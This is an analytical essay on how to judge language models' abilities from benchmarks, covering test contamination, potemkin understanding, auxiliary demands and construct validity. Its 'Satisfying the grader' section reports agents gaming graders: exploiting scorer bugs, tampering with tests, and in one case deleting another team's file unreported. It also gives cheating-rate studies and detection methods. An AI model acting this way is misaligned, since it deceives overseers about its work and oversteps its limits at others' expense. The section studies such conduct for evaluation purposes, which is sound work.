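The strongest evidence comes from base models, which developers have trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Evaluators usually give such a model a few solved examples and then a question, and stop it once it has answered. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* let four base models keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered the question and then wrote out the next questions from the same test, in order and with their answers. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it reproduced a misspelling of "example" from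 the original.

The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the official answer, when none of it was in the prompt. By this standard, 96.3% of HumanEval questions counted as leaked for ERNIE, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. The researchers then recalculated each model's scores on 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points.

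This correction shows how widespread the leak was, but it's a poor estimate of what ERNIE can do. ERNIE's corrected score on HumanEval is 3.66%, yet a 2026 model can almost certainly solve more than one in 25 short programming problems. The published figures also let us calculate ERNIE's accuracy separately for the questions it recited and for the rest.

| Benchmark | Share recited | Published score | Accuracy on recited questions | Accuracy on the rest |
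|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 92% | 86% |

ERNIE did almost as well on the questions it didn't recite, so it may have most of the abilities being tested, and memory may have added only a few points. But the rest of each test was probably in the training data too, and a model can remember an answer without being able to recite the whole question. Only new questions could show how much of its score came from memory.

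### When memory makes up for an unfair test

The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from public software projects, and the solutions are public too. *BenchChecker* (2026) recalculated the scores of the ten leading entries after removing the problems it identified as contaminated. On the hardest group examined, bugs that take one to four hours to fix, every entry lost more than 20% of its score (for example, falling from 50% to below 40%). On easier bugs, the loss was under 10%. *BenchChecker* concludes that models rely more on memory as bugs get harder. Some of the effect may also have occurred because the removed problems were easier than the others in the same group.

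OpenAI had already stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. For some problems, all three could reproduce the official fix or the problem's exact wording. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number to do this.

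OpenAI also found the opposite fault, that the benchmark could fail a model that had solved the problem. Engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, often failed, and judged that 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Many of the tests rejected working programs, in some cases because they required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned.

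GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't specify. In its chain of thought, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this setting, and guessed that the hidden tests would check for it. Because the model relied on this memory to meet an unfair requirement, its success is poor evidence of programming ability. Likewise, if a model wrote a working program but failed because it couldn't guess the setting's name, that would be poor evidence that it lacked the ability. A score that combines such cases can contain errors in both directions, which may not cancel out.

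### Satisfying the grader

An agent that can edit files and run programs may also get undeserved credit by changing the test, finding the answer key or producing something that only looks like the finished work. Researchers call this reward hacking, because training rewards whatever the grader accepts. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring program. The models showed that they knew users wouldn't want this and rejected such methods when asked about them, so they hadn't misunderstood the task.

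In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results from a test of how often agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

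Gray Swan's idea of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one example from Faisal's article, an agent had to free space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. A program that checked only the amount of free space would have passed the run.

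To identify a cheating run, someone has to look beyond the result that the agent was supposed to produce. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared three methods on programming problems where cheating was easy, and checked them against human review:

- Run the finished program on extra tests that the agent never saw. A program that only contains the expected outputs of the visible tests will fail these.
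- Detect whether the agent edited the files that contain the tests.
- Give the agent's work to another language model and ask whether it cheated.

The language model was highly effective in clear cases, and the extra tests added little. This is understandable, because a genuine attempt with a mistake can also fail a hidden test, while a reader of the code can see whether it attempts the problem at all. Detecting edits to the test files is more certain but catches less, since an agent can instead write the expected outputs into its own program.

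How often a model cheats also depends on the opportunities it gets. On CheatBench, a separate test built by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%, and the next best model cheated 39% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. On Gray Swan's scenarios, the rate for Opus 5.5 was 4.1%, as TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports. A CheatBench author told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. The two figures are therefore not fixed properties of the model, and they don't measure what share of its successes on an ordinary benchmark came from cheating.

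A run in which the agent cheats doesn't show that it lacks the ability either, because it may have been able to do the work but found an easier way to pass. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the output was directed at the grader rather than the task, so it isn't evidence of success or failure at the task. It makes sense to discard such runs, but with the same caution as for the discarded additions, because a model may cheat mostly on the harder problems.

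### Potemkin understanding

A model can also pass a test without having memorised the questions and still lack the ability that passing would show in a human. People who can explain what a haiku is can normally recognise one, but this may not hold for models. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses this possibility to argue generally against testing models with human examinations. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades that supposedly gave the impression of prosperous settlements.

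The argument starts from how examinations work. Nobody can test a student on every case a concept does or doesn't apply to, but a few questions are enough because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question will reveal the mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues put this in mathematical form. An interpretation *f* of a concept labels each relevant piece of text *x* as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone set *S* is a smallest set of questions that only a person with the correct interpretation would get entirely right. That is, for every interpretation *f* that a human might have,

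if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A model has potemkin understanding if it answers everything in *S* correctly but its interpretation is not *f*\*. Its correct answers then don't show that it understands, although the same answers from a person would. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a benchmark designed for humans is a valid test of a model's understanding only if the model misunderstands in the ways humans do.

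The conclusion is slightly stronger than the mathematics supports. The paper proves that the test is valid if the possible interpretations are the same for models as for people. The test would also be valid if models' misunderstandings were completely unlike people's, as long as each one led to a wrong answer somewhere in *S*. The argument is still serious, because examiners know from long experience how students go wrong but don't know this about models, so they can't tell whether the questions would reveal a model's mistakes.

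### How often models fail to apply what they can define

To find out how common the problem is, Mancoridis and colleagues used two procedures. In one, they tested whether models that correctly defined a concept could also use it. They chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models had to define each concept, judge whether examples fitted it, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

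The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, the table shows the "potemkin rate" and the share of wrong answers behind it. The two differ for judging examples because guessing gets half of these right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make a potemkin rate of 1 mean chance.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
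| Judge an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

Stating a definition might be too easy a keystone, since we often want to see students apply a formula before we believe they understand it. Mancoridis and colleagues also required some correct judgements of examples, and found that this helped only modestly. But they credited a model with understanding only if it then got ten more questions right, which a person who is right 95% of the time would do only about 60% of the time.

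The other procedure works without human graders. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. If it is right, it writes five new questions about the same concept and answers them. It also writes a subtly wrong version of each answer. The same model then grades all the answers without being told which are which. The potemkin rate averaged 0.62 over nine models, on the scale where 1 means chance. This means the grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time.

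Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because a model that grades its own wrong answer as right has misunderstood something without adding to the count. But the procedure can also overcount. If a model tries to insert a subtle error but leaves the answer correct, and then grades it as correct, the procedure records a misunderstanding, even though the model's failure was in writing a plausible mistake, which is a different skill.

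### Misunderstanding or lapse?

The definition of potemkin understanding does not allow for performance failures. It treats each answer as showing how the model interprets the concept, so a single slip means that the model has the wrong interpretation. By that standard, Chomsky's speakers would count as misunderstanding English whenever they lost track of a sentence with too many nested clauses.

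Some of the tasks also required much more than understanding the concept. To produce an example of a literary technique, a model might have to write about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity". In game theory, it might have to construct a table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes and no number used twice. Gemini 2.0 failed every game theory task of this kind, but its potemkin rate for judging game theory examples was only 0.36. The constraints probably explain part of the difference.

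The leading example from Mancoridis and colleagues could show either conflicting ideas of a concept or a mistake in applying it. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues see conflicting ideas of the same concept, and say that no human would give this combination of answers. But Dennett's boy at the lemonade stand also recognises his mistake when a customer points it out, and Dennett took this as a sign that the boy was trying to give the right change.

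To tell a misunderstanding from a lapse, an evaluator could remove the extra constraints, or let the model revise its work, and see whether the errors disappear. Repeating a question would also help, because lapses should vary between attempts, while someone who believes a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables makes the same error every time. Evaluators should also give people the same test, since Mancoridis and colleagues describe failures that they think no competent human would show but report no human scores. For the psychology questions, the answer key was the majority opinion of three psychologists about Reddit posts, so even experts might not score close to 100%.

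"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" also tested whether models contradict themselves. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and was then asked, in a separate conversation, whether it was an example. On a scale where 1 means chance, the rate of self-contradiction was 0.64 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for o3-mini and 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1, which both reason before they answer. If the extra computation removes the contradictions, conflicting concepts are not the only explanation for them. But DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the other models overall at applying the concepts. Its potemkin rates were 0.47 for judging examples, 0.39 for producing them and 0.52 for editing them, so a lack of time to think was not the only cause of its failures.

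The rates therefore probably overstate how much these models, which date from early 2025 or before, misunderstood. A safer, narrower conclusion is that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can apply the concept. The internet is full of definitions of the haiku, and a model can learn to predict them without being able to count syllables.

### Altering what a model represents

When no question can distinguish between two explanations of a model's answers, an evaluator has to look inside the network. A probe is not enough, because the network may not use the information the probe finds. BERT, for example, did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a sentence's subject from its object. Yet after training on MNLI, it scored 0% on the HANS items that swapped the two, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". McCoy and colleagues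 concluded that BERT most likely had the information, but that it hadn't learned from MNLI how that information affects whether one sentence implies another.

Researchers can test whether a feature affects a model's answers by changing the feature and seeing whether the answers change. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, based a definition of competence on this method. They divide the properties of a task's inputs into those that determine the right answer and those that are merely present. In choosing between "is" and "are", for instance, the right answer depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, not on whether a phrase such as "a genus of apes" follows it. By their definition, a model is competent to the extent that its answers depend on the properties that determine the right answer and not on the others.

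The test takes four steps:

1. Train a probe to read a property, such as whether the subject is plural, from the activations at some layer of the network.
2. Use the probe to find a small change to the activations that makes it read the opposite value.
3. Put the altered activations back and let the remaining layers run.
4. Compare the model's new answer with the answer that the task requires after such a change.

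If the altered property is "plural subject", a competent model should switch from "are" to "is". If it is the presence of an extra phrase, the answer should stay the same. The idea is close to Harding and Sharadin's perturbation test, but the change takes place inside the network instead of in the question. Davies and colleagues measure competence as the average agreement between the model and the task over many inputs *x* and many settings *z* of the properties:

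competence = average of *S*(*M*(*x* | do(*z*)), *G*(*x* | do(*z*)))

Here *M* is the model's answer, *G* is the answer according to the task's causal structure, and do(*z*) means that the researchers set the properties to *z*. *S* scores the agreement between the two answers from 0 to 1. The researchers tried the method on BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, with 14 relations between words. One task was to fill the gap in "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light", where the right answer, "device", depends on what kind of thing a laser is. Altering the model's representation of that relation should change the answer, but altering other relations, such as being a part of something, should not.

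Changing a model's representations could help with cases that answers alone leave open. If a model fills the gap from a memorised sentence, for example, changing its representation of the relation may have no effect. The same method could show whether a model uses the same representation of a rhyme scheme when it explains the scheme and when it writes a poem in it. That would be better evidence about potemkin understanding than another set of poems.

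The results are less reliable when an alteration removes too little or too much. Davies and colleagues describe earlier work by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who removed information about parts of speech and other grammatical features from BERT's activations and found that BERT relied on such features to varying degrees. But when they removed a feature from an early layer, later layers could often recover it, probably because the method removed only the simplest form in which the network stored it. An unchanged answer may mean that the feature plays no part, or that the researchers didn't fully remove it. A changed answer can also mislead, since an alteration aimed at one feature may damage others that the model uses.

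## Deciding which limits count against a model

Knowing exactly how a network reached a wrong answer may not settle whether the mistake counts against the model. Suppose researchers trace a wrong sum to a layer that garbles the last digit. One evaluator might say that the model can add but the layer interferes, while another might say that getting the last digit right is part of adding. Successes raise the same problem, because a critic can call any method the model used a trick. Unless evaluators agree before the test on what counts, people can explain away any result, whether it is a failure or a success.

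### Two criteria

Millière and Rathkopf look for such a rule in how scientists explain mechanisms. An explanation picks out a few of the many causes of a behaviour and assumes that the others stay constant or matter little. When that assumption fails, a system may do badly even though the mechanism is intact. In the mirror test, for example, researchers mark an animal's body and see whether it uses a mirror to find the mark. An animal that recognises itself may still fail because it doesn't care about the mark.

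One of their criteria concerns auxiliary demands, which are test requirements that lower performance and are conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Having to say which of two sentences is better English is an auxiliary demand in a test of grammar, because it lowers models' scores and a speaker can follow a rule of grammar without being able to judge sentences on request.

Under the other criterion, a failure is auxiliary if its cause lies outside the parts that produce the system's successes. A demand that is trivial for a person may therefore be an obstacle for a model, and an evaluator can't identify such demands by thinking about the task alone.

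To apply the first criterion, an evaluator needs a clear description of the ability and a comparison of scores with and without the demand. The second requires some knowledge of the mechanism and assumes that the network has parts with separate functions. An evaluator can reach opposite conclusions about the same limit depending on which criterion they use.

### The letters of "strawberry"

Language models became notorious for answering that "strawberry" contains two r's. The usual excuse is that their input isn't divided into letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokeniser splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", and splits it differently after a space or in capitals. The model has to learn from other text how each piece is spelled.

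Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, compare this to a limit of perception, which reveals little about a model's cognitive abilities. The first criterion supports that comparison if the test is meant to measure counting, since people who can't make out the letters on a sign may still be able to count. But if the test is meant to measure knowledge of spelling, the limit counts against the model, because the model should know the letters inside the tokens.

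The excuse also holds only if tokens cause the mistakes, and the evidence for this is mixed. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) describes an experiment that gave models words as single-letter tokens, and rejects tokenisation as the explanation for their miscounting. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, asked seven models about strings of 4 to 10 characters. The number of tokens in a string hardly predicted whether a model counted a letter correctly (the average correlation was −0.05). The length of the string (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31) were better predictors. When models had to find a letter's position instead, they did worse if the letter was inside a long token, so tokenisation is a better excuse for misplacing letters than for miscounting them.

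Rabe and colleagues tested the excuse more directly by training small models with and without built-in information about each token's spelling. The information raised accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4% on questions about how often a letter occurs in a word. The lack of spelling information was evidently one obstacle, but the model that had it still got nearly three quarters of the answers wrong.

To apply the second criterion, researchers have to look inside the network. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, did this with 12 models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, which had to say whether a letter occurred once, twice or three times. The models did little better than guessing. Yet probes could read letter counts from their earlier layers, and a few components near the end of the network made the right answer less likely. Datta and colleagues conclude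 that the models often compute the answer and then suppress it.

That sounds like an auxiliary failure, but the second criterion is hard to apply here. The Qwen and Gemma models gave the same answer, usually 1, to nearly every question. Such a model is right a third of the time without counting, so it may have no real successes whose cause could be compared with that of its failures.

Counting the items in a list is a clearer case, because models often succeed at it. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven models lists of 3 to 15 items. When a model miscounted a list of common words, a probe could still recover the true number 85% to 96% of the time. The researchers then reversed the output of one late component in a Qwen model and halved its strength. This corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 right ones wrong. The component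 that contributed to the errors evidently also helped produce correct answers. By the second criterion, these failures therefore count against the model, even though the true number was present inside it.

### Calculators, memory and a table of sums

Suppose a model has to work out how many pencils are in 347 boxes of 128. It correctly writes 347 × 128 but gives the result as 44,316 instead of 44,416. With a calculator, it gets the right answer. If the test is meant to measure whether the model can turn a problem into a calculation, multiplication is an auxiliary demand and the calculator removes it. If the test is meant to measure multiplication, the calculator replaces the skill being tested. Therefore, no list of permitted tools can suit every test.

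The two criteria give different results for memory limits. The rules of addition apply to numbers of any length, but no physical system can store them all, so a memory limit is conceptually independent of the ability to add and would not count against the system by the first criterion. But the memory that overflows during a forty-digit sum also held the carried digits in every shorter sum the system got right, so the failure would count against the system by the second.

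The first verdict is more plausible, and an experiment can support it. A person who loses track during mental arithmetic can finish the sum on paper by the same method. Likewise, if a model succeeds on longer sums when given more working space and nothing else changes, memory was the obstacle. If it still fails at the same length, limited memory doesn't excuse the failure. The Tower of Hanoi results fit the second case, because the models failed at eight disks with most of their token budget unused.

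Conversely, some successes seem like they shouldn't count. A machine can get every sum of two two-digit numbers right by looking it up in a table of 8,100 entries. Millière and Rathkopf deny that such a machine is competent at addition, because it can't apply what it has stored to new cases. They are right about addition in general. But if the specification covers only two-digit numbers, there are no new cases, and the machine meets the standard. An evaluator who wants to exclude it has to include longer numbers in the specification.

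A memory limit excuses a system's failure only if adding blank memory would fix it. Blank memory is all that a system with a general method for addition needs to handle three-digit sums, but it wouldn't help the table until somebody filled in 810,000 new answers.

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a conversational version of the table, a machine that looks up every reply in a database of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, reply to the suspicion that language models work this way. Models memorise some passages, but their capacity to memorise is limited, and they also produce text that isn't in their training data. This answers the general suspicion, but a model may still have memorised the answers to a particular test.

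### The dispute over letter-string analogies

If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? Most people answer "i j k m", because they see that the last letter has moved one place along the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed such puzzles as a simple setting for studying analogy. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave them to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates, and GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of puzzle. Webb and colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model.

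Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on similar puzzles in its training data. Hodel and West (*Response*, 2023) therefore used a scrambled alphabet beginning "x y l k w b", printed in the prompt. Lewis and Mitchell (*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2024) moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced it with a list of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while three GPT models did much worse with the altered ones. Averaged over all alphabets, people scored 75.4% on these puzzles and GPT-4 scored 45.2%. On the hardest puzzles, people scored 26.0% and GPT-4 scored 19.5%, and the alphabet made little difference to either.

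Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that a scrambled alphabet adds a demand, because the model has to work out the positions of two letters in an unfamiliar list to see how they are related. Language models are bad at counting, and GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time when asked how far apart two letters were in such an alphabet.

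A version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs did about as well as people. When told not to run any code, the same version scored 22.5%, almost the same as ordinary GPT-4 at 21.7%. This control shows that running code made the difference, and not some other feature of the augmented version. Letting GPT-4 write a chain of thought helped too, but less.

The preprint of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), shows how GPT-4 used code on a puzzle in which "q a h v" changed to "q a h m". GPT-4 wrote a program to look up the letters' positions, which showed that the last letter had moved from 15 to 17. It then wrote a second program to apply the same two-place move to "k w b f", which gave the correct answer, "k w b t". On one type of puzzle that also involved steps of two, GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong. In those nine, it treated the step as one and didn't use code to measure it.

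Lewis and Mitchell answered that the puzzles don't require counting, because solvers only need to know which letter comes after which, not that "b" is the sixth letter of the scrambled alphabet. They had also tested models on this, and GPT-4 correctly gave the next or previous letter in an altered alphabet at least 97% of the time. They added that the inventors of the puzzles had deliberately kept arithmetic out of them. Millière and Rathkopf partly side with Webb and colleagues. They suggest that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take, but that this is easy for someone who can look back at the alphabet.

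Noticing how one letter is related to another is part of analogy, because the solver has to carry that relation over to the new string, but numbering the letters is not, since people solve the puzzles without it. GPT-4 could name the next letter when asked, but it was very bad at saying how two given letters were related. The two tests used different versions of GPT-4, so the comparison isn't exact. The code turned the letters into numbers, which made the relation much easier to see.

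Webb and colleagues point out that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 did so without being told to. This is a good reply to the charge that it was reciting its training data. But the experiment shows only that GPT-4 could find a numerical relation and apply it to a new case with a code tool, not that it could find relations in an unfamiliar ordering without the tool, which is what Lewis and Mitchell had tested.

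In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave simple letter-string puzzles to adults, children aged 7 to 9 and several models. The table shows the average share of correct answers for each alphabet.

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
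| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |

The children made many mistakes, but no more with symbols than with letters. Claude 3.5 did worse with symbols, even though it could find neighbouring items about equally well in all three alphabets. Ignorance of the order doesn't explain its decline, but the answer limit might. Stevenson and colleagues restricted the models' answers to ten tokens, which left no room for a chain of thought. All the models in this dispute date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are more useful as a lesson in method than as a guide to current abilities.

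### The human yardstick

Webb and colleagues admit that people don't write programs to solve letter puzzles. Some critics would take that difference as proof that GPT-4 lacked the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks real competence if its method differs substantially from the human one, however well it performs. They argue that a model with a general method of addition can add, even if no person adds that way. The table of sums doesn't qualify because it is too narrow, and it wouldn't qualify even if people used such tables.

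Human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and models learned from human writing, so one could object that evaluators have nothing else to compare models with. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for, not as a condition that a model must meet. They take this idea from the philosopher Ali Boyle. They also warn against defining an ability by what the brain is made of. If addition required neurons by definition, computers could not add, whatever experiments showed.

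To avoid this, they recommend describing abilities at the level of algorithms. But an algorithm can be as specific to humans as a neuron. Schoolchildren add from right to left and carry, and a definition of addition that required this would exclude a model that used a different but equally general method. Marr's computational level is a safer standard because it specifies the correct sums but not how to compute them. The algorithm matters later, when an evaluator wants to know whether the model's method will work beyond the cases tested.

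Millière and Rathkopf expect the list of abilities to change as researchers learn more about how models work. A category that suits one model may also not suit another. Counting the items in a list, for instance, seems to be a single skill in people, but the models that Ait Hou and colleagues tested made different kinds of errors on identical prompts. Several often gave a nearby even number when the right answer was odd, while nearly all of a Llama model's wrong answers were too low.

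An evaluator who revises the list risks redefining an ability to fit whatever a model happens to do well. "Analogy in familiar alphabets" is a fair description of what the GPT models could do without tools, but shortening it to "analogy" would be misleading. A revised category should also correctly predict how the model will do on tests that weren't used to revise it.

Human errors are also part of the standard for judging models. Grzankowski and colleagues mention the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Psychologists look for the rule of thumb that misleads people in certain situations, rather than concluding that people can't judge such probabilities. An evaluator who finds a similar pattern in a model should do the same before deciding that an ability is missing.

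### Formal and functional competence

Sometimes the choice of specification alone decides whether a limit counts against a model. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald and colleagues distinguished formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, from functional linguistic competence, which is the ability to use the language in the world. Functional competence also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. They judged that the language models of the time had largely mastered formal competence but were unreliable in functional competence.

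"There are 44,316 pencils in the boxes" is a grammatical English sentence, but it is false. The mistake counts if the ability being tested is specified functionally, but not if it is specified formally, because arithmetic is then independent of that ability. Neither of the criteria in Millière and Rathkopf helps an evaluator choose between these specifications, because both criteria start from a description of the ability. So two people could agree on everything the model did and still disagree about whether it is competent in English.

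The division rests partly on evidence about the human brain. Kean and colleagues (2026) explain that the brain areas people use to understand and produce language respond strongly to syntax, but not to arithmetic, computer code or social reasoning. This is a good reason to separate these abilities in people. Webb and colleagues caution that abilities that are linked or separate in people need not be so in AI systems. A model might use much the same circuits for grammar and arithmetic. Even then, the division would help evaluators say what they are testing and discourage them from taking fluent prose as a sign of sound reasoning.

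### Can anyone refute a claim of competence?

Critics may object that nobody can refute a claim of competence if its defenders are free to choose specifications and excuses. Grzankowski and colleagues examine a common argument against such claims, which holds that a model with a general ability should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough, so a failure is a reason to doubt that it has the ability. They accept this argument only when no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having the ability. This condition is reasonable, but an inventive defender can nearly always find such an explanation in the prompt, the tokens, the memory or some late layer of the network.

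The charge is fair against anyone who says only that a model could succeed if nothing interfered. It loses its force if the defender accepts three conditions:

- The defender names the obstacle before running the test that is supposed to reveal it.
- Performance recovers when evaluators remove the obstacle and change nothing else.
- The remedy doesn't supply the answer.

Some excuses have failed under these conditions. If splitting items into many tokens made lists hard to count, models should do worst on lists of random strings, which have about four times as many tokens per item as common words. All seven models that Ait Hou and colleagues tested did better on the random strings, and one Qwen model scored 92% on them compared with 70% on common words. This refutes the simple version of the excuse, but it doesn't show that splitting items into many tokens is harmless, because random strings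 are also easier to tell apart.

Recovery can also be partial. Adding spellings to the small models that Rabe and colleagues trained supported the claim that missing spellings were limiting their performance, but not the stronger claim that these models could count letters well if they had the spellings.

The third condition is the hardest to check, because a remedy can supply the answer without anyone intending it. Ait Hou and colleagues corrected about 28% of a Gemma model's errors on lists of odd length by pushing its internal activations in a chosen direction. But on lists the model had been counting correctly, the same push lowered its accuracy from 100% to 35%. The push had moved the model towards certain answers whether or not they were right. Evaluators should therefore test a remedy on cases where it ought to change nothing, as well as on the failures it is meant to fix.

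An excuse confirmed for one model may not apply to another, even if both make the same mistakes. Adjusting a late component corrected 20% to 25% of these mistakes in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in the Gemma model.

Each failed excuse makes a defender's claim less credible, though the defender can always name a new one and no series of tests can rule out every possible obstacle. An excuse that predicts which questions the model will get wrong, as Stich's soft line requires, deserves more trust than one that only fits the errors already seen. Those who dismiss a success as a trick have the same obligations. McCoy and colleagues met them, because correct answers from BERT on the HANS items would have proved their suspicion wrong.

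## Designing a test from a specification

The best time to name a suspected obstacle or shortcut is while writing the test. A specification can help an evaluator decide which items to include, which changes to an item should or should not alter the answer, which demands to remove, and which background conditions to search.

### Redesigning the line puzzle

Suppose a test should measure whether a model can work out the order of any two people in a line from facts about neighbours. The specification covers every pair, so most questions should be about people in the middle of the line, not the two at the ends. These questions also prevent a model from scoring well by relying on a single fact about each person. Someone in the middle has one neighbour in front and one behind, so that shortcut gives the right answer only about half the time.

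The specification also shows which changes to an item should change its answer. Swapping the two names in the question should reverse the answer, and so should swapping them throughout the facts while leaving the question alone. Shuffling the facts, renaming everybody or writing "Bob is behind Amy" for "Amy is in front of Bob" should make no difference. Some obvious changes don't make fair items. For example, if the evaluator reverses one fact in the middle of the list, the facts no longer describe a single line, and there may be no right answer to score.

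Scoring such questions in pairs makes guessing less effective. A model that guesses at random gets both answers right only 25% of the time, and a model that always says yes never gets both right if the correct answers are opposite.

A line of 1,024 people takes 1,023 facts to describe, so the model also has to find the relevant ones in a long text. To check whether this demand causes the failures, the evaluator can ask separately about facts that the list states outright. If the model gets these questions wrong too, its other failures are weak evidence about its reasoning. But if a company wants software that reads long lists, finding the facts is part of the job, and the evaluator should keep that demand in the test.

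The search over background conditions should include different reasoning budgets as well as different prompts, because GPT-5.4's score rose by almost 23 points when it could reason before answering. The evaluator should also exclude in advance any prompt that gives the answer away.

### Construct validity and its parts

Social scientists call an ability of this kind a construct, a quantity that nobody can measure directly in the way one can measure height. Construct validity began as a concern of psychologists, who needed to know whether their tests really measured such things as personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe several parts of it, which a benchmark of mathematical reasoning can illustrate:

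- Face validity: the questions look like questions about mathematics.
- Content validity: they cover all the important parts of the ability.
- Ecological validity: they resemble the situations in which people would use it.
- Predictive validity: the scores forecast later performance.
- Convergent validity: the scores agree with those on other tests of mathematical reasoning.
- Discriminant validity: they agree less with scores on tests of other abilities.

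Evaluators can check convergent and discriminant validity with correlations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of MATH, FrontierMath, AIME 2024 and MathBench, which should rank models similarly if they all measure mathematical reasoning. If their scores correlated as strongly with a reading test as with each other, they might be measuring something more general.

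With language models, these correlations depend heavily on which models the evaluator includes. If all the models in the sample have an ability, or none do, the correlations can't reveal it because it produces no differences between the models. The ADeLe Team, who favour a different method, report that one correlation study found three underlying abilities, another found one, and Epoch AI found two. They attribute these differences to changes in the models and a narrow choice of benchmarks.

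Content validity doesn't depend on other models, but it does require a specification, because nobody can judge whether a test covers an ability until someone has said what the ability includes. Many benchmarks lack a widely accepted definition of what they measure. Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition.

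Benchmark designers often chose questions for convenience. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% used only readily available datasets, while 17.1% used random sampling for at least some items. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will do with larger numbers.

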